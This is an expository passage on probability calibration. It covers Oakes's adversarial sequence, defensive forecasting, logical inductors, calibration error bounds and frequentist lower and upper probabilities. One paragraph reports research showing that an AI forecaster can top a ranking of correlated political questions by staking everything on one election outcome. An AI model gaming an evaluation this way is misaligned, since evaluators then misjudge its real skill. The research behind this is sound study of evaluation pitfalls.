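Suppose the pair is 45% and 55%, whose ranges meet at 50%. It has rained on 10 more than half of the 45% days and on 5 fewer than half of the 55% days. The forecaster then says 45% with probability 1/3 and 55% with probability 2/3. If it rains, either the 10 becomes 10.5 or the 5 becomes 4.5. If it stays dry, either the 10 becomes 9.5 or the 5 becomes 5.5. Whichever weather Nature chooses, the expected sum of the squares of these two numbers rises by exactly 0.25. In general, the expected sum of squares over all forecasts rises by at most 1 a day. After n days, a typical excess is therefore at most about √n, which is negligible compared with n. The remaining error also vanishes if the forecaster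 switches to narrower ranges as the record grows.

The forecaster in this method needs no knowledge of meteorology. Perchet points out that the result can be read negatively, since it means a calibration test can't distinguish an ignorant strategist from an expert.

The method also requires ever finer forecasts, because with any fixed rounding Nature can prevent the error from vanishing. V'yugin (2008), in *A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting*, considers forecasts whose possible values are at least Δ apart. Nature makes the day dry if the forecaster is more likely than not to state a probability of rain above 50%, and rainy otherwise. Then the errors on either the days with forecasts above 50% or the remaining days, summed and divided by the number of all days so far, reach at least 0.25Δ infinitely often. For forecasts in whole percentages, this is a quarter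 of a percentage point.

A second limit is that no computable forecaster, even a randomized one, can pass every computable test on every sequence. V'yugin (2008), in *On Sequences with Non-Learnable Subsequences*, constructs a coin-tossing algorithm that, with probability as close to 1 as we like, produces a sequence on which every computable randomized forecaster fails. For each forecaster, there is a computable rule that uses past outcomes to select days and exposes an error of at least 1/16.

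### Continuous tests

The other way to get around Oakes's construction is to keep the forecasts deterministic and weaken the test. Sham Kakade and Dean Foster required the average error to vanish only under weights that vary continuously with the forecast, a condition they called weak calibration. *Defensive Forecasting* (Vovk, Takemura and Shafer 2018, first presented in 2005) reaches a similar result through betting, with a proof of only a few lines.

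Each day, a skeptic announces how many shares in rain, S(p), to buy at each possible price p, where a negative number means selling. S must be a continuous function of p. The forecaster then chooses p, and the skeptic's capital changes by S(p) × (outcome − p). The forecaster can stop this capital from ever growing:

- If S(p) is zero for some p, the forecaster chooses that p, and no trade takes place.
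- If S(p) is always positive, the forecaster chooses 1. The skeptic pays a full dollar for each share and can't gain.
- If S(p) is always negative, the forecaster chooses 0. The skeptic sells shares for nothing and can't gain.

Since S is continuous, it can't go from positive to negative without being zero somewhere, so there are no other cases. The argument works however the weather comes about. Any continuous betting strategy that would make a bettor rich from a certain kind of error can therefore be used to construct a forecaster who never makes that error in the long run.

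The quality of the forecasts depends on what the skeptic tests. If the skeptic bets only on the average error over all forecasts, the forecaster can say 100% whenever it has rained more often than forecast and 0% whenever it has rained less often. Vovk and colleagues show that the total error then never exceeds 1, although the forecasts are absurd. So an unweighted test excludes very little, even when it requires convergence. To get sensible forecasts, the skeptic has to divide the capital among many bets, each active only when the forecast falls in a narrow, fuzzy band.

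Vovk and colleagues tried a simplified forecaster of this kind on 1,000 random bits with equal chances of 0 and 1. Its forecasts were almost identical to those of Laplace's rule, which follows the running frequency. They then added 1,000 zeros followed by 1,000 ones. The forecasts fell quickly during the zeros and rose again during the ones, but stayed near 50% for a while on the way to 100%.

On Oakes's sequence, such a forecaster's forecasts converge to 50%. Rain follows the forecasts just below 50%, and dry weather follows those at 50% or just above. A sharp threshold at 50% would separate the two groups and expose large errors in both. Continuous weights can't separate them, because nearly equal forecasts get nearly equal weights. An observer who can measure the forecasts only with finite precision can't separate them either.

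The continuity of traders in logical induction serves the same purpose. The sentence χ, which is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents, applies Oakes's rule to a market. A sequence of such sentences, one for each day, can't make a logical inductor fail. If their prices were below 48 cents infinitely often, a generable weighting could select prices below 49 cents, with the usual linear rise, and every selected sentence would be true. The bias would then stay below −0.5, contradicting recurring unbiasedness. The same argument applies to prices above 52 cents and to any other fixed distance from 50, so the prices converge to 50 cents.

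Garrabrant and colleagues set their market's prices much as the defensive forecaster does. They combine the traders into one continuous trader and look for prices at which it can gain almost nothing in any possible world. Finding a zero crossing is enough for a single forecast, but they need Brouwer's fixed-point theorem because a market prices many sentences at once.

The two ways around Oakes's construction are closely related. Kakade and Foster took a weakly calibrated method and rounded its forecasts at random, which made it calibrated in the ordinary sense, up to a small error. If the method gives 50.3%, the forecaster announces 50% with probability 0.7 and 51% with probability 0.3. These probabilities vary continuously with the unrounded forecast, so they act as fuzzy weights that divide the day between the two announced values. Very little randomness is enough, since the announced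 value is always within one percentage point of the unrounded forecast.

### Belot's theorem and Bayesian certainty

In *Failure of Calibration Is Typical*, Belot (2013) studies a weak standard that he calls high-low calibration. A forecaster meets it if the average error converges to zero on the days with forecasts of at least 50% and on the days with lower forecasts, ignoring either group if it is finite. Mark Schervish had shown in 1985 that every forecaster fails this test on uncountably many sequences. Belot proves that the sequences on which any given forecaster fails are topologically typical.

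His proof uses a game in which two players take turns extending a finite weather record by as many days as they like. By a theorem of John Oxtoby, a property of sequences is typical exactly when the second player can always force it. To force a failure of calibration, the second player applies Oakes's rule on each turn, and if the record is n days long, 10n more days are enough. At least 5n of them fall into the same group, where each has an error of at least 0.5 in the same direction. The n earlier days, even with the worst possible errors in the other direction, can't bring the size of that group's average error below 0.25. This happens on every turn, so at least one of the two groups has an average error of 0.25 or more in size infinitely often.

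On typical sequences, however, both averages also return to zero infinitely often, unless their group is finite. To show this, we apply the earlier argument with long runs of 0s and 1s only to the days in one group. When the group's total error is positive, we make each further day in the group rainy, and when it is negative, we make each one dry. On other days we choose whatever weather leads to another day in the group. Either the average comes as close to zero as we like, or at some point no continuation adds a day to the group. On typical sequences, then, every forecaster, good or bad, fails the high-low test if it requires convergence and passes if it requires only a limit point.

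Belot criticizes the Bayesian's certainty of being calibrated. He compares forecasting with a problem studied by David Freedman, estimating the probabilities of a chance process with infinitely many possible outcomes. In Freedman's problem, typical priors fail to find the true probabilities in typical cases, but some priors always succeed, so a statistician can avoid the bad ones. In forecasting, every prior typically fails the high-low test but gives its failures probability zero. Belot argues that if rationality requires people to have such priors, it requires them to be certain of success at a task at which they know success is rare.

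Dawid had already answered Schervish that the sequences on which all computable forecasters fail must be sparse in some sense, because every computable Bayesian gives them probability zero. Belot's theorem shows that they are not sparse topologically. But topologically typical sequences can together have probability zero, as they do under fair coin tosses, so a forecaster may still have good reason to ignore them. Belot does establish that a forecaster's certainty of being calibrated comes from the prior and not from the forecasting problem.

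Belot allows that a pragmatic statistician can dismiss the result, since Schervish had argued that calibration has little to do with practical questions. Another reply is that the theorem depends on the sharp threshold at 50%. The forecasts of any deterministic method are the conditional probabilities of some prior, so a defensive forecaster is also a Bayesian. With a suitable mixture of continuous tests, this Bayesian is weakly calibrated on every sequence, so not every prior typically fails under tests that can't separate 49.9999% from 50%.

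### Limit points of the forecasts

Perchet also uses limit points, which he calls accumulation points, to question the force of Oakes's construction. He considers limit points of the forecasts, whereas limit-point calibration concerns limit points of the average error.

His example is a forecaster who says exactly 1/2 on odd days and 1/2 − 1/n on even days. Under Oakes's rule, all the odd days are dry and all the even days rainy:

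| Day | Forecast | Weather |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.5 | dry |
| 10 | 0.4 | rain |
| 99 | 0.5 | dry |
| 100 | 0.49 | rain |
| 999 | 0.5 | dry |
| 1,000 | 0.499 | rain |

The only limit point of the forecasts is 1/2. Any window around 1/2, however narrow, eventually contains nearly all the forecasts, and it rains on half of those days, so the forecaster is calibrated by this standard. The forecaster is not calibrated under the usual definition, which tests a window around every number. One window that fails the test runs from 0.50 to 0.52, even though every forecast is at least one percentage point from its center, 0.51. This window includes the forecasts of exactly 1/2, which lie on its edge, but none of the lower ones, and it never rains on days when the forecast is exactly 1/2.

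Perchet suggests testing calibration only at limit points of the forecasts. Under this test, Oakes's argument fails, as does any similar argument in which a fixed rule makes the weather depend only on the current forecast. Perchet leaves open whether some deterministic forecaster meets this standard against every possible Nature. Weak calibration doesn't immediately settle the question, because each window still has sharp edges, and the forecasts may accumulate at an edge as well as at the center.

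### A predictor with vanishing bias on every sequence

Solomonoff induction predicts a sequence of bits by mixing a large class of hypotheses, giving more weight to those with shorter descriptions. In *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, Damini Kusum studies a version in which programs can consult a *reflective oracle*. This is an idealized device that answers questions about the output probabilities of programs, including programs that consult the same oracle. It may answer at random in borderline cases, where a definite answer could lead to a contradiction like that of χ.

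The resulting predictor mixes a class of hypotheses that includes every hypothesis a program can compute from the predictor's own forecasts. It also *dominates* each of these hypotheses: for each one there is a fixed number, such as 2¹⁰⁰, and the probability the hypothesis assigns to any record is at most that many times the probability the predictor assigns to it.

Kusum's Proposition 2.10 concerns weights that a program can compute from the current forecast. Such weights are continuous, because a program can read only finitely many digits of the forecast before it outputs an approximate weight. If the weights on a sequence have an infinite sum, the weighted bias converges to 0. This holds on every sequence, including those in which the frequency of 1s never settles and those chosen to defeat the predictor.

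The proof turns a bet into a hypothesis. Let p be the predictor's probability that the next bit is 1, w the weight and y a small number. The new hypothesis multiplies the probability of each outcome, 1 or 0, by

1 + y × w × (outcome − p).

With p = 0.4, w = 1 and y = 0.1, the probability of a 1 rises from 0.4 to 0.424 and that of a 0 falls from 0.6 to 0.576, so the two still add up to 1. Because a program can compute this hypothesis from the predictor's forecasts, the predictor dominates it. The product of the factors for all days so far therefore stays below a fixed bound.

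Suppose the predictor kept saying 40% while half the bits were 1s. Each pair of a 1 and a 0 would multiply the product by 1.06 × 0.96 = 1.0176. After 1,000 days the new hypothesis would have given the record about 6,000 times the probability the predictor gave it, and the ratio would pass 2¹⁰⁰ in fewer than 8,000 days. If 2¹⁰⁰ is the bound, the predictor has to change its forecasts before then.

In general, taking logarithms as in the proof about the trader who reinvests, and using both y and −y, gives

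|bias after n days| ≤ A/(y × Wₙ) + y,

where Wₙ is the total weight so far and A is a constant that depends on y. As Wₙ grows, the first term vanishes, so the bias eventually stays within any margin larger than y. Since y can be as small as we like, the bias converges to 0.

Proposition 2.12 applies this to a fuzzy band of forecasts between a and b. If the predictor's forecasts fall in the band often enough that the weights sum to infinity, every limit point of the weighted frequency of 1s lies between a and b. The frequency may keep oscillating inside the band, but the average forecast must track it.

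The result is a limit and not just a limit point because the inequality holds on every day. The product of the factors is the fortune of a gambler who reinvests, like the trader in the feedback theorem. If the bias were far from zero late in the record, even briefly, the fortune would already be enormous at that moment, which the bound rules out. Because outcomes are immediate, the gambler can adjust every stake to the current fortune. A trader on clusters can't, which is why the general theorem for logical inductors guarantees only a limit point.

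If each outcome were seen immediately, clusters would be easy to forecast. A forecaster could give the conditional probabilities, which are 50% for the first sentence of each block and 0% or 100% for the rest. After the 111,111 sentences of the six-block example, the total error would be at most 3, which is a bias below 0.00003 in size.

Kusum's predictor is more idealized than a logical inductor, since it needs the oracle, while an ordinary algorithm can compute a logical inductor's prices.

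### Error rates over a finite horizon

With immediate feedback, researchers also look for the smallest expected calibration error that a randomized forecaster can guarantee after T days against any adversary. For each forecast value p, the usual measure compares the number of rainy days on which the forecaster said p with the number that p implies, then adds up the absolute differences. In the small weather record with 45 forecasts, the total is 1, because it rained on six of the ten 50% days and the other two rows matched exactly.

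Foster and Vohra's bound grows like T^(2/3). To see roughly why, suppose the forecaster knows each day's true probability of rain and rounds it to one of k evenly spaced values. Rounding adds a total error of about T/k. Chance adds about √(T/k) for each value, or √(kT) altogether. The two errors are equal when k is T^(1/3), and each is then T^(2/3). For a million days, this means 100 values and an error of about 10,000. A minimax argument then shows that a randomized forecaster can do equally well without knowing the true probabilities.

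Nobody improved the exponent for more than two decades, until Dagan, Golowich and colleagues (2024) did so in *Breaking the T^(2/3) Barrier for Sequential Calibration*, using a game that extends one by Mingda Qiao and Gregory Valiant. The game is played on a row of cells. In each round, one player points to an empty cell. The other may erase minus signs to its left and plus signs to its right, and then must put a plus or minus sign in the cell. The first player wants many signs to survive, and the second wants few.

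Each cell stands for a narrow range of probabilities. A plus in a cell means that too many of the days given that forecast were rainy, and a minus means that too few were. If today's probability of rain is below a forecast marked with a plus, using that forecast again reduces its error. In the game, this corresponds to erasing a plus on the right. Dagan and colleagues showed that if at most about n^(1−ε) signs survive n rounds on n cells, some forecaster has an error of at most about T^(2/3 − ε/18). They then proved that the condition holds for some ε above zero, but did not calculate its value.

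*Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T^(2/3)* (Dai and Fishelson, 2026) gave the first explicit exponent below 2/3, using a simpler strategy for placing the signs and a more efficient translation into forecasts. Earlier that year, Zhang had improved on 2/3 by an unspecified amount with a forecaster that runs in polynomial time, which the minimax argument does not guarantee.

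| Result | Kind of bound | Growth of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Foster and Vohra, 1998 | upper | T^(2/3) |
| Qiao and Valiant, 2021 | lower | T^0.528 |
| Dagan and colleagues, 2024 | upper | T^(2/3 − η) for some unspecified η > 0 |
| Dagan and colleagues, 2024 | lower | T^0.54389 |
| Zhang, 2026 | upper, in polynomial time | T^(2/3 − η) for some unspecified η > 0 |
| Dai and Fishelson, 2026 | upper | T^0.662942288 |

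The best possible exponent lies between 0.54389 and 0.662942288. The lower bound of T^0.54389 holds even if the adversary ignores the forecasts. Leaving out constant factors, the lower bound for a million days is about 1,800 and the explicit upper bound is about 9,500, compared with 10,000 for the classical upper bound. The new upper bound falls to half the classical one only after about 10⁸¹ days.

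## Reporting a range when the frequency has no limit

Calibration compares a single stated probability with a frequency. On clusters the frequency never converges, so perhaps a forecaster should report a range instead. Whether a range is right depends on what a probability describes. In *On Individual Risk*, Dawid (2018) distinguishes "groupist" theories, in which probability belongs to a collection of cases, from "individualist" theories, in which it belongs to a single case.

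*Strictly Frequentist Imprecise Probability* (Fröhlich, Derr and Williamson, 2023) starts from Richard von Mises's groupist theory of 1919. Von Mises defined the probability of an event as the limit of its relative frequency in an infinite sequence, and required the same limit in every subsequence that a given set of selection rules can pick out. He thought it meaningless to speak of the probability of a single event. Dawid points out that nobody can observe infinitely many trials, so the existence of the limit is always an assumption. On clusters, the frequency oscillates and has no limit, so von Mises's definition gives no probability.

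### Popper's accumulation points

Karl Popper wanted to avoid assuming that the relative frequency converges. In a passage of *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* quoted in *Problems with Popper* (Whiting, 2012), he proposed using its accumulation points, also called limit points, which always exist because relative frequencies are bounded.

The limit points of a running frequency fill an interval, so there is either exactly one or a continuum of them. Popper saw that having many was a problem and required a unique limit point. Whiting, a harsh critic, objects that this brings back the requirement of convergence, although Popper denied that it did. Whiting is right about the mathematics, since a bounded sequence with only one limit point converges to it.

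According to Whiting, Popper also claimed the freedom to choose sections of a sequence that behave as desired. On clusters with fair coins, a similar freedom would permit any answer, because someone who reads the frequency only on suitable days can make the readings converge to 0.2, 0.5 or 0.9.

### Keeping all the limit points

Fröhlich and colleagues use the whole set of limit points as the statistical description of the sequence. The lower limit of the frequency becomes the event's *lower probability* and the upper limit its *upper probability*. If the frequency converges, both equal von Mises's probability.

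For the statements "the number n begins with the digit 1", the frequency keeps moving between 1/9 and 5/9, and for their negations it moves between 4/9 and 8/9:

| Statement | Lower probability | Upper probability |
|---|---|---|
| n begins with 1 | 1/9 | 5/9 |
| n does not begin with 1 | 4/9 | 8/9 |
| Sum | 5/9 | 13/9 |

The ordinary probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 1. Their lower probabilities can add up to less than 1, and their upper probabilities to more, because the two frequencies reach their lowest points at different times.

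Fröhlich and colleagues defend these bounds for what they call mass decisions, in which someone accepts the same gamble at every step and cares only about the long-run average. The average loss must not keep returning to any fixed positive amount. If an insurer charges the same fee for every sentence and pays 1 dollar for each true one, the smallest fee that meets this requirement is the upper probability.

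On clusters with fair coins, that fee is one dollar. If the insurer charged 50 cents per sentence, it would have collected 5,555.50 dollars by day 11,111 of the six-block example and paid out 11,010, a loss of 49 cents per sentence. By day 111,111 it would be ahead by 40 cents per sentence, but losses of nearly 50 cents per sentence would keep recurring. A person who buys a share every day at a fixed price and wants the same protection can pay at most the lower probability, which is 0.

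Every closed interval between 0 and 1 is the set of limit points of the frequency of truth for some sequence of statements. The limit points run from 0.3 to 0.6, for example, if the sequence has true statements until the frequency passes 0.6, then false ones until it drops below 0.3, and keeps alternating this way. With more than two possible outcomes, the frequencies form a point with several coordinates, and the limit points may form a more complicated shape. Fröhlich and Williamson (2024) prove in *Data Models With Two Manifestations of Imprecision* that a set of such points can be the set of limit points exactly when it is nonempty, closed and connected.

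### Walley and Fine's estimator

The frequentist theory of lower and upper probability goes back to Walley and Fine's *Towards a Frequentist Theory of Upper and Lower Probability* (1982). In their model of independent repetitions, the same set of probabilities governs every trial, and nothing singles out one member of the set. If a coin's chance of heads ranges from 1/3 to 2/3, two heads in a row have a lower probability of 1/9 and an upper probability of 4/9. They found that their models favor unstable frequencies, and they concluded that an objective view of probability does not require probabilities to be additive.

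Fröhlich and Williamson use urns to explain how a range of this kind differs from ignorance about a fixed chance. Suppose someone knows only that an urn contains between 30% and 40% black balls, and repeatedly draws a ball and puts it back. The frequency of black converges to one number in the range, which more draws reveal more precisely. If each draw instead comes from a different urn with between 30% and 40% black balls, the frequency ends up in the range but may never converge.

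To estimate the lower probability from n trials, Walley and Fine take the minimum of the late relative frequencies:

min { rⱼ : k(n) ≤ j ≤ n },

where rⱼ is the frequency after j trials. The starting point k(n) has to grow without limit, because otherwise one unlucky run at the beginning could fix the minimum for good. The maximum over the same days estimates the upper probability. With k(n) = √n, the six-block example gives:

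| Day | Days counted | Minimum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,111 | 34 to 1,111 | 0.090 | 0.909 |
| 11,111 | 106 to 11,111 | 0.090 | 0.991 |
| 111,111 | 334 to 111,111 | 0.099 | 0.991 |

With fair coins, these estimates converge to 0 and 1 with probability 1. The days from √n to n cover about half of all the blocks so far. Once there are enough blocks, that half always includes long runs of true blocks and long runs of false ones.

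The same estimator fails if the blocks grow like 10 to the power 10ᵏ. At the end of a block, all the days from √n to n lie inside that block, and the earlier blocks have little effect on the frequency over those days. The minimum and maximum are both close to 1 after a true block and both close to 0 after a false one, so the estimated range is a tiny interval that keeps jumping between the two. A slower-growing k(n) would fix this case but would fail on still longer blocks.

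Fröhlich and Williamson prove that for every choice of k(n) there are sequences on which the estimator has no limit. The estimator's lower limit is always correct, but this is little improvement on the plain running frequency, which has the same lower limit.

Walley and Fine proved that their estimator succeeds in a weaker sense, under their own model and with a suitable k(n). *Statistical inference with belief functions* (Cuzzolin, 2026) compares the result to Bernoulli's law of large numbers. As n grows, the lower probability that the estimate misses by δ or more becomes negligible relative to the lower probability that it comes within δ. But both lower probabilities go to zero, that of success more slowly. The lower probability of success goes to zero because the model also allows a coin whose chance of heads is 2/3 on every toss, and for that coin the estimate will almost certainly end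 up near 2/3, far from the lower probability of heads, 1/3.

### The range and the price of a single sentence

The range of limit points need not be a range of reasonable prices for the next sentence, as two examples from Fröhlich and Williamson show. Both use one coin with a 1/3 chance of heads and another with a 2/3 chance. In the first, the coins alternate, and the frequency of heads converges to 1/2. In the other, the coin depends on the second binary digit of the toss number. The 1/3 coin is tossed if that digit is 0, and the 2/3 coin if it is 1. The limit points of the frequency then run from 4/9 to 1/2.

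| Sequence | Limit points of the frequency | Chance on a single trial |
|---|---|---|
| Two coins, alternating | 1/2 | 1/3 or 2/3 |
| Two coins, chosen by binary digit | 4/9 to 1/2 | 1/3 or 2/3 |
| Clusters, one hidden fair coin per block | 0 to 1 | 1/2 |

A forecaster who trades at prices between 4/9 and 1/2 loses money to any bettor who knows the schedule. The bettor buys shares worth 2/3 of a dollar on average for at most 1/2, and sells shares worth 1/3 on average for at least 4/9. The bettor gains an average of at least 1/6 of a dollar per share bought and 1/9 per share sold, and can keep doing so indefinitely.

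For the two coins the range is too narrow, as it contains neither coin's chance. It is far too wide for clusters, where every sentence has a chance of 1/2. Fröhlich and Williamson prove that if trials are independent, then with probability 1 the frequency has the same limit points as the average chance. Independent trials with a constant chance of 1/2 would therefore have a frequency that converges to 1/2. The frequency on clusters oscillates only because a single coin decides every sentence in a block.

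The argument for reporting the range is that it describes the record truthfully. It is wrong to say that half of the cluster sentences are true in the long run, because the proportion has no long-run value. Anyone with a stake in all the sentences needs to know this. A person who buys a share in each of the 100,000 sentences of block 6 at 50 cents will gain or lose 50,000 dollars, and the price alone does not show that risk.

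The argument for reporting a single number is that no patient bettor can beat it. Suppose the coins are fair and a bettor buys or sells at 50 cents, spreading the trades over the blocks according to a patient generable weighting. The bettor's average profit per share then goes to zero.

A forecaster who reports the range from 0 to 1, and so buys only at 0 and sells only at 1, can't lose money either, but turns down excellent trades. Suppose someone offers one share from each block at 10 cents. In the six-block example, the six shares cost 60 cents and pay 3 dollars, and with fair coins the long-run average gain is 40 cents per share.

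The range also changes with the weighting. If each block counts once, or if sentence n has weight 1/n, the range on clusters shrinks to the single point 1/2. A single sentence has no range of its own, because it can belong to many sequences. So the single number is the better answer to how likely a particular sentence is. Fröhlich and Williamson would estimate the range of the overall frequency only when people judge forecasts on the whole record and the forecasts have to stay constant. A forecaster on clusters can consistently report 50% for each sentence and limit points from 0 to 1 for the running frequency.

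### Models that set only bounds

A range can also be an assumption about the process that produces the data. *Forecasting using incomplete models* (Kosoy, 2017) defines an *incomplete model* as a convex set of probability distributions over infinite sequences, meaning it includes every mixture of its members. In one such model, every second bit repeats the bit before it, and the other bits are unrestricted. Another describes a sensor with three possible readings that gives a random reading 30% of the time, so each reading has a probability of at least 0.1 whatever process the sensor is observing.

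Kosoy proves that, under mild technical conditions, any countable list of incomplete models has a forecaster that learns all the true ones. If the process satisfies a model on the list, the distance between the forecasts and that model goes to zero with probability 1. This holds even if an adversary sees the forecasts before choosing everything that the model leaves open.

The proof adapts the market of logical induction. When a forecast lies outside a convex set of distributions, some bet against it has a positive expected profit under every distribution in the set. Kosoy assigns each model gamblers who make such bets, and chooses the forecasts so that the gamblers together make no profit. If a model were true and the forecasts stayed away from it, its gamblers' profits would grow without limit.

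Theorem 2.6 in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* covers a narrower class of models but adds a bound on the total error. A computable rule gives a lower and an upper bound on the probability that the next bit is 1, and the bounds may depend on all the bits so far. Let dₙ be the distance from the predictor's forecast on day n to the permitted interval, with dₙ = 0 if the forecast lies inside. For every process that respects the bounds,

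2 × E[d₁² + d₂² + d₃² + …] ≤ (K + C) × ln 2,

where E is the expected value, K is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes the bounds, and C is a constant that doesn't depend on them. The sum is therefore finite with probability 1, so dₙ converges to zero. If K + C were 1,000, the expected number of days on which the forecast misses the interval by more than 0.1 would be at most about 34,700.

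Damini Kusum's proof compares the predictor with a corrected version of itself, which moves each forecast to the nearest permitted value. If the bounds are 0.6 and 0.8, a forecast of 0.4 becomes 0.6. When the true chance is 0.6, this correction raises the expected logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome by 0.081. The gain is larger if the true chance is higher. In general the gain is at least 2dₙ², which is 0.08 here. Because the predictor dominates the corrected version, the total gain can't exceed (K + C) × ln 2, so large corrections must become rare.

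The earlier theory did not guarantee this. Kusum recounts that Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane found a sequence in which every second bit repeats the one before, yet ordinary Solomonoff induction keeps failing to predict some of the repeated bits with confidence. They used the predictor's forecasts to choose the other bits.

If the forecaster sees each outcome before making the next forecast, the clusters example fits an incomplete model. The permitted interval is 0 to 1 on the first day of each block, and on every other day it contains only the previous day's truth value. By Theorem 2.6, the forecasts on those other days converge to the truth, even if an adversary chooses the first value in every block. If the block's truth value stays hidden until the block ends, the theorem doesn't apply, because the forecaster can't use the previous day's outcome.

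On the first days, an interval from 0 to 1 permits a forecast of 0.9 as well as 0.5. Narrowing the interval to the single point 1/2 gives a model that is true if the coins are fair, and the forecasts on first days then converge to 1/2 with probability 1.

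## Why a finite record can look badly calibrated

Limits and limit points are defined for infinite sequences, but every record of forecasts is finite. A good forecaster's record can look badly calibrated because many forecasts share one answer, because the theory doesn't limit how long errors take to shrink, because the answers that arrive first are not typical, or because the measure of calibration penalizes honesty.

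### Forecasts that share one answer

Suppose a forecaster gives probability p to each of N statements, and the statements fall into groups whose members are all true or all false together. Let the groups have sizes b₁, …, bₘ and be independent of one another, and let p be the right probability. A group of size b adds b × (p − truth value) to the total error, and this amount has variance b² × p(1 − p). The average error therefore has mean zero and variance

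p(1 − p) × (b₁² + … + bₘ²) / N².

If all N statements were independent, the variance would be p(1 − p)/N. The grouped record varies by chance as much as a record of

N² / (b₁² + … + bₘ²)

independent forecasts would. This number is its effective sample size.

After m blocks of the clusters sequence, N is (10ᵐ − 1)/9 and the squared block sizes add up to (100ᵐ − 1)/99. The effective sample size is then

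(11/9) × (10ᵐ − 1)/(10ᵐ + 1),

which is 1 after the first block, 1.198 after the second, and approaches 11/9. After ten blocks the forecaster has made 1,111,111,111 forecasts, and they carry about as much evidence about calibration as 1.22 coin tosses. The number rises for a while in each new block, because the new digit adds information, but it never reaches 20/9. It falls again as the block outgrows everything before it.

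If each block is r times as long as the last, the effective sample size approaches (r + 1)/(r − 1):

| Growth factor | Effective sample size in the long run | Typical error of a correct 50% forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.22 | 45 points |
| 2 | 3 | 29 points |
| 1.1 | 21 | 11 points |
| 1.01 | 201 | 3.5 points |

The last column gives the standard deviation of the average error. It stays the same however long the record becomes, so more data doesn't help. This is why Garrabrant and colleagues call the calibration of a reasoner who correctly says 50% on clusters "abysmal".

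Ordinary forecasting has milder versions of the problem. Suppose someone makes 1,000 forecasts at 70%, and 70% is the correct probability for each. The forecasts fall into ten independent groups of 100, such as questions settled by ten different elections, and the statements in each group are either all true or all false. The effective sample size is then 10, so the share of true statements can only be a multiple of 10% and has a standard deviation of 14.5 percentage points. It has only a 27% chance of being exactly 70%, and a 15% chance of being 50% or lower.

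An analyst who assumed the 1,000 forecasts were independent would expect a standard deviation of only 1.45 points. Even a share of 60% or 80% would lie almost seven standard errors from 70%. This analyst would reject a perfectly calibrated forecaster 73% of the time.

Correlated answers within a group reduce the effective sample size even when they aren't identical. If any two answers in the same group have a correlation of ρ, the effective sample size of this record is 1,000/(1 + 99ρ). A correlation of 0.1 reduces it to 92.

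Bad forecasters can also benefit when the answers to many questions depend on the same event. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of questions about US politics in 2025, which an AI model has to answer as if it were 2023, when the presidential election looked like a 50/50 race. The model has the best chance of topping the ranking if it picks one winner and answers every question on that assumption. It then does extremely well half the time and fails completely the other half. This is a more realistic case of the gambler who always says heads.

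### No deadline for convergence

The theorems about logical inductors describe what happens eventually. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no one can calculate how long to wait, even for the simplest kind of convergence, in which the price of a single theorem approaches 1.

"Logical Induction" proves in Proposition 5.5.1 that no algorithm can compute, for every sentence φ and margin ε, a day after which φ's price stays above 1 − ε if φ is a theorem. This holds for any logical inductor for a theory that can represent computable functions, such as Peano arithmetic.

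To prove this, suppose an algorithm could. Given any sentence φ, we could then run two searches side by side:

- one for a proof of φ;
- one for a whole number b and a day n later than f(φ, 1/b) on which the price of φ is 1 − 1/b or less.

If φ is a theorem, the first search succeeds, and the second never does because f rules it out. If φ is not a theorem, the first search never succeeds, but the second does, because the price of an unprovable sentence converges to a number below 1. We could therefore decide whether φ is provable by running both searches until one succeeds. But no algorithm can decide this for every sentence, because such an algorithm could be used to decide which computer programs eventually halt.

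The proof relies on the price of an unprovable sentence φ staying away from 1. Roughly, a trader can sell one share of φ when the price exceeds 1/2, another when it exceeds 3/4, another when it exceeds 7/8, and so on. These sales risk at most one dollar in total (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …). Since the axioms don't prove φ, a world in which φ is false remains plausible forever, and in that world each sale earns at least 50 cents. If the price converged to 1, the trader would make infinitely many sales and exploit the market.

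A second theorem, Closure under Finite Perturbations, is a bigger obstacle to testing a record. If two markets have the same prices on all but finitely many days, then either both are logical inductors or neither is. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a logical inductor that remains one even after someone ruins its beliefs on the 23rd day by setting every price to zero.

Given a trader that exploits the first market, the proof constructs one that exploits the second. The original strategy might place different orders in the second market forever, because an order on a late day can depend on an early price. For example, it might buy a number of shares each day equal to the price of φ on day 1. The new trader therefore stores the finitely many early prices from the first market and uses them in place of the second market's. From the day the markets agree, it makes the same trades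 at the same prices as the original. Its profit differs from the original's only by a fixed amount gained or lost in the early days, so it exploits the second market.

Any finite list of prices is the beginning of some logical inductor. We can take the prices that Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm computes, replace those for the first million days with whatever we like, and still have a logical inductor. So no finite record, however bad, can show that a market isn't a logical inductor. A good record can't show that it is one either, because the market might price every sentence at 50 cents from the next day on.

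The limit-point condition by itself is just as untestable from a finite record. With fixed weights, changing the prices on N days moves the bias by at most N divided by the total weight so far. This bound goes to zero as the total weight grows, so the limit points stay the same. Ordinary calibration has the same weakness because it is defined as a limit.

We can say more if we know which algorithm produced the prices. Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm numbers the efficient traders before combining them, and their proof implies that trader number k, if held to a budget of b dollars, gains less than 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars in every plausible world. For trader number 100 with a budget of one dollar, this bound is about 7.6 × 10³⁰ dollars. If that trader gained a cent a day from some persistent mistake, it could go on for 7.6 × 10³² days before the algorithm had to correct the mistake.

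Learning anything from a real record therefore requires testing a stronger hypothesis than the asymptotic guarantee. One such hypothesis is that each stated probability was correct given what the forecaster knew, and that certain groups of outcomes were independent.

### Questions that resolve early

Even correct probabilities for independent events can look badly wrong if the record includes only events whose outcomes are already known. Suppose a forecaster answers 1,000 questions of the form "will this happen within ten years?" and rightly gives each of them 30%. An event that happens early settles its question at once, but nobody can answer No until the ten years are over. If the risk is the same every year, the record develops like this on average:

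| Time since the forecasts | Known Yes | Known No | Share of Yes among known answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 35 | 0 | 100% |
| 5 years | 163 | 0 | 100% |
| 10 years | 300 | 700 | 30% |

For ten years, the forecaster appears to have underestimated every risk. In a mixed record, the effect is smaller and harder to notice. If the same forecaster also gave a correct 30% to 1,000 one-year questions, the combined record after one year would contain 335 Yes answers out of 1,035, or 32.4%.

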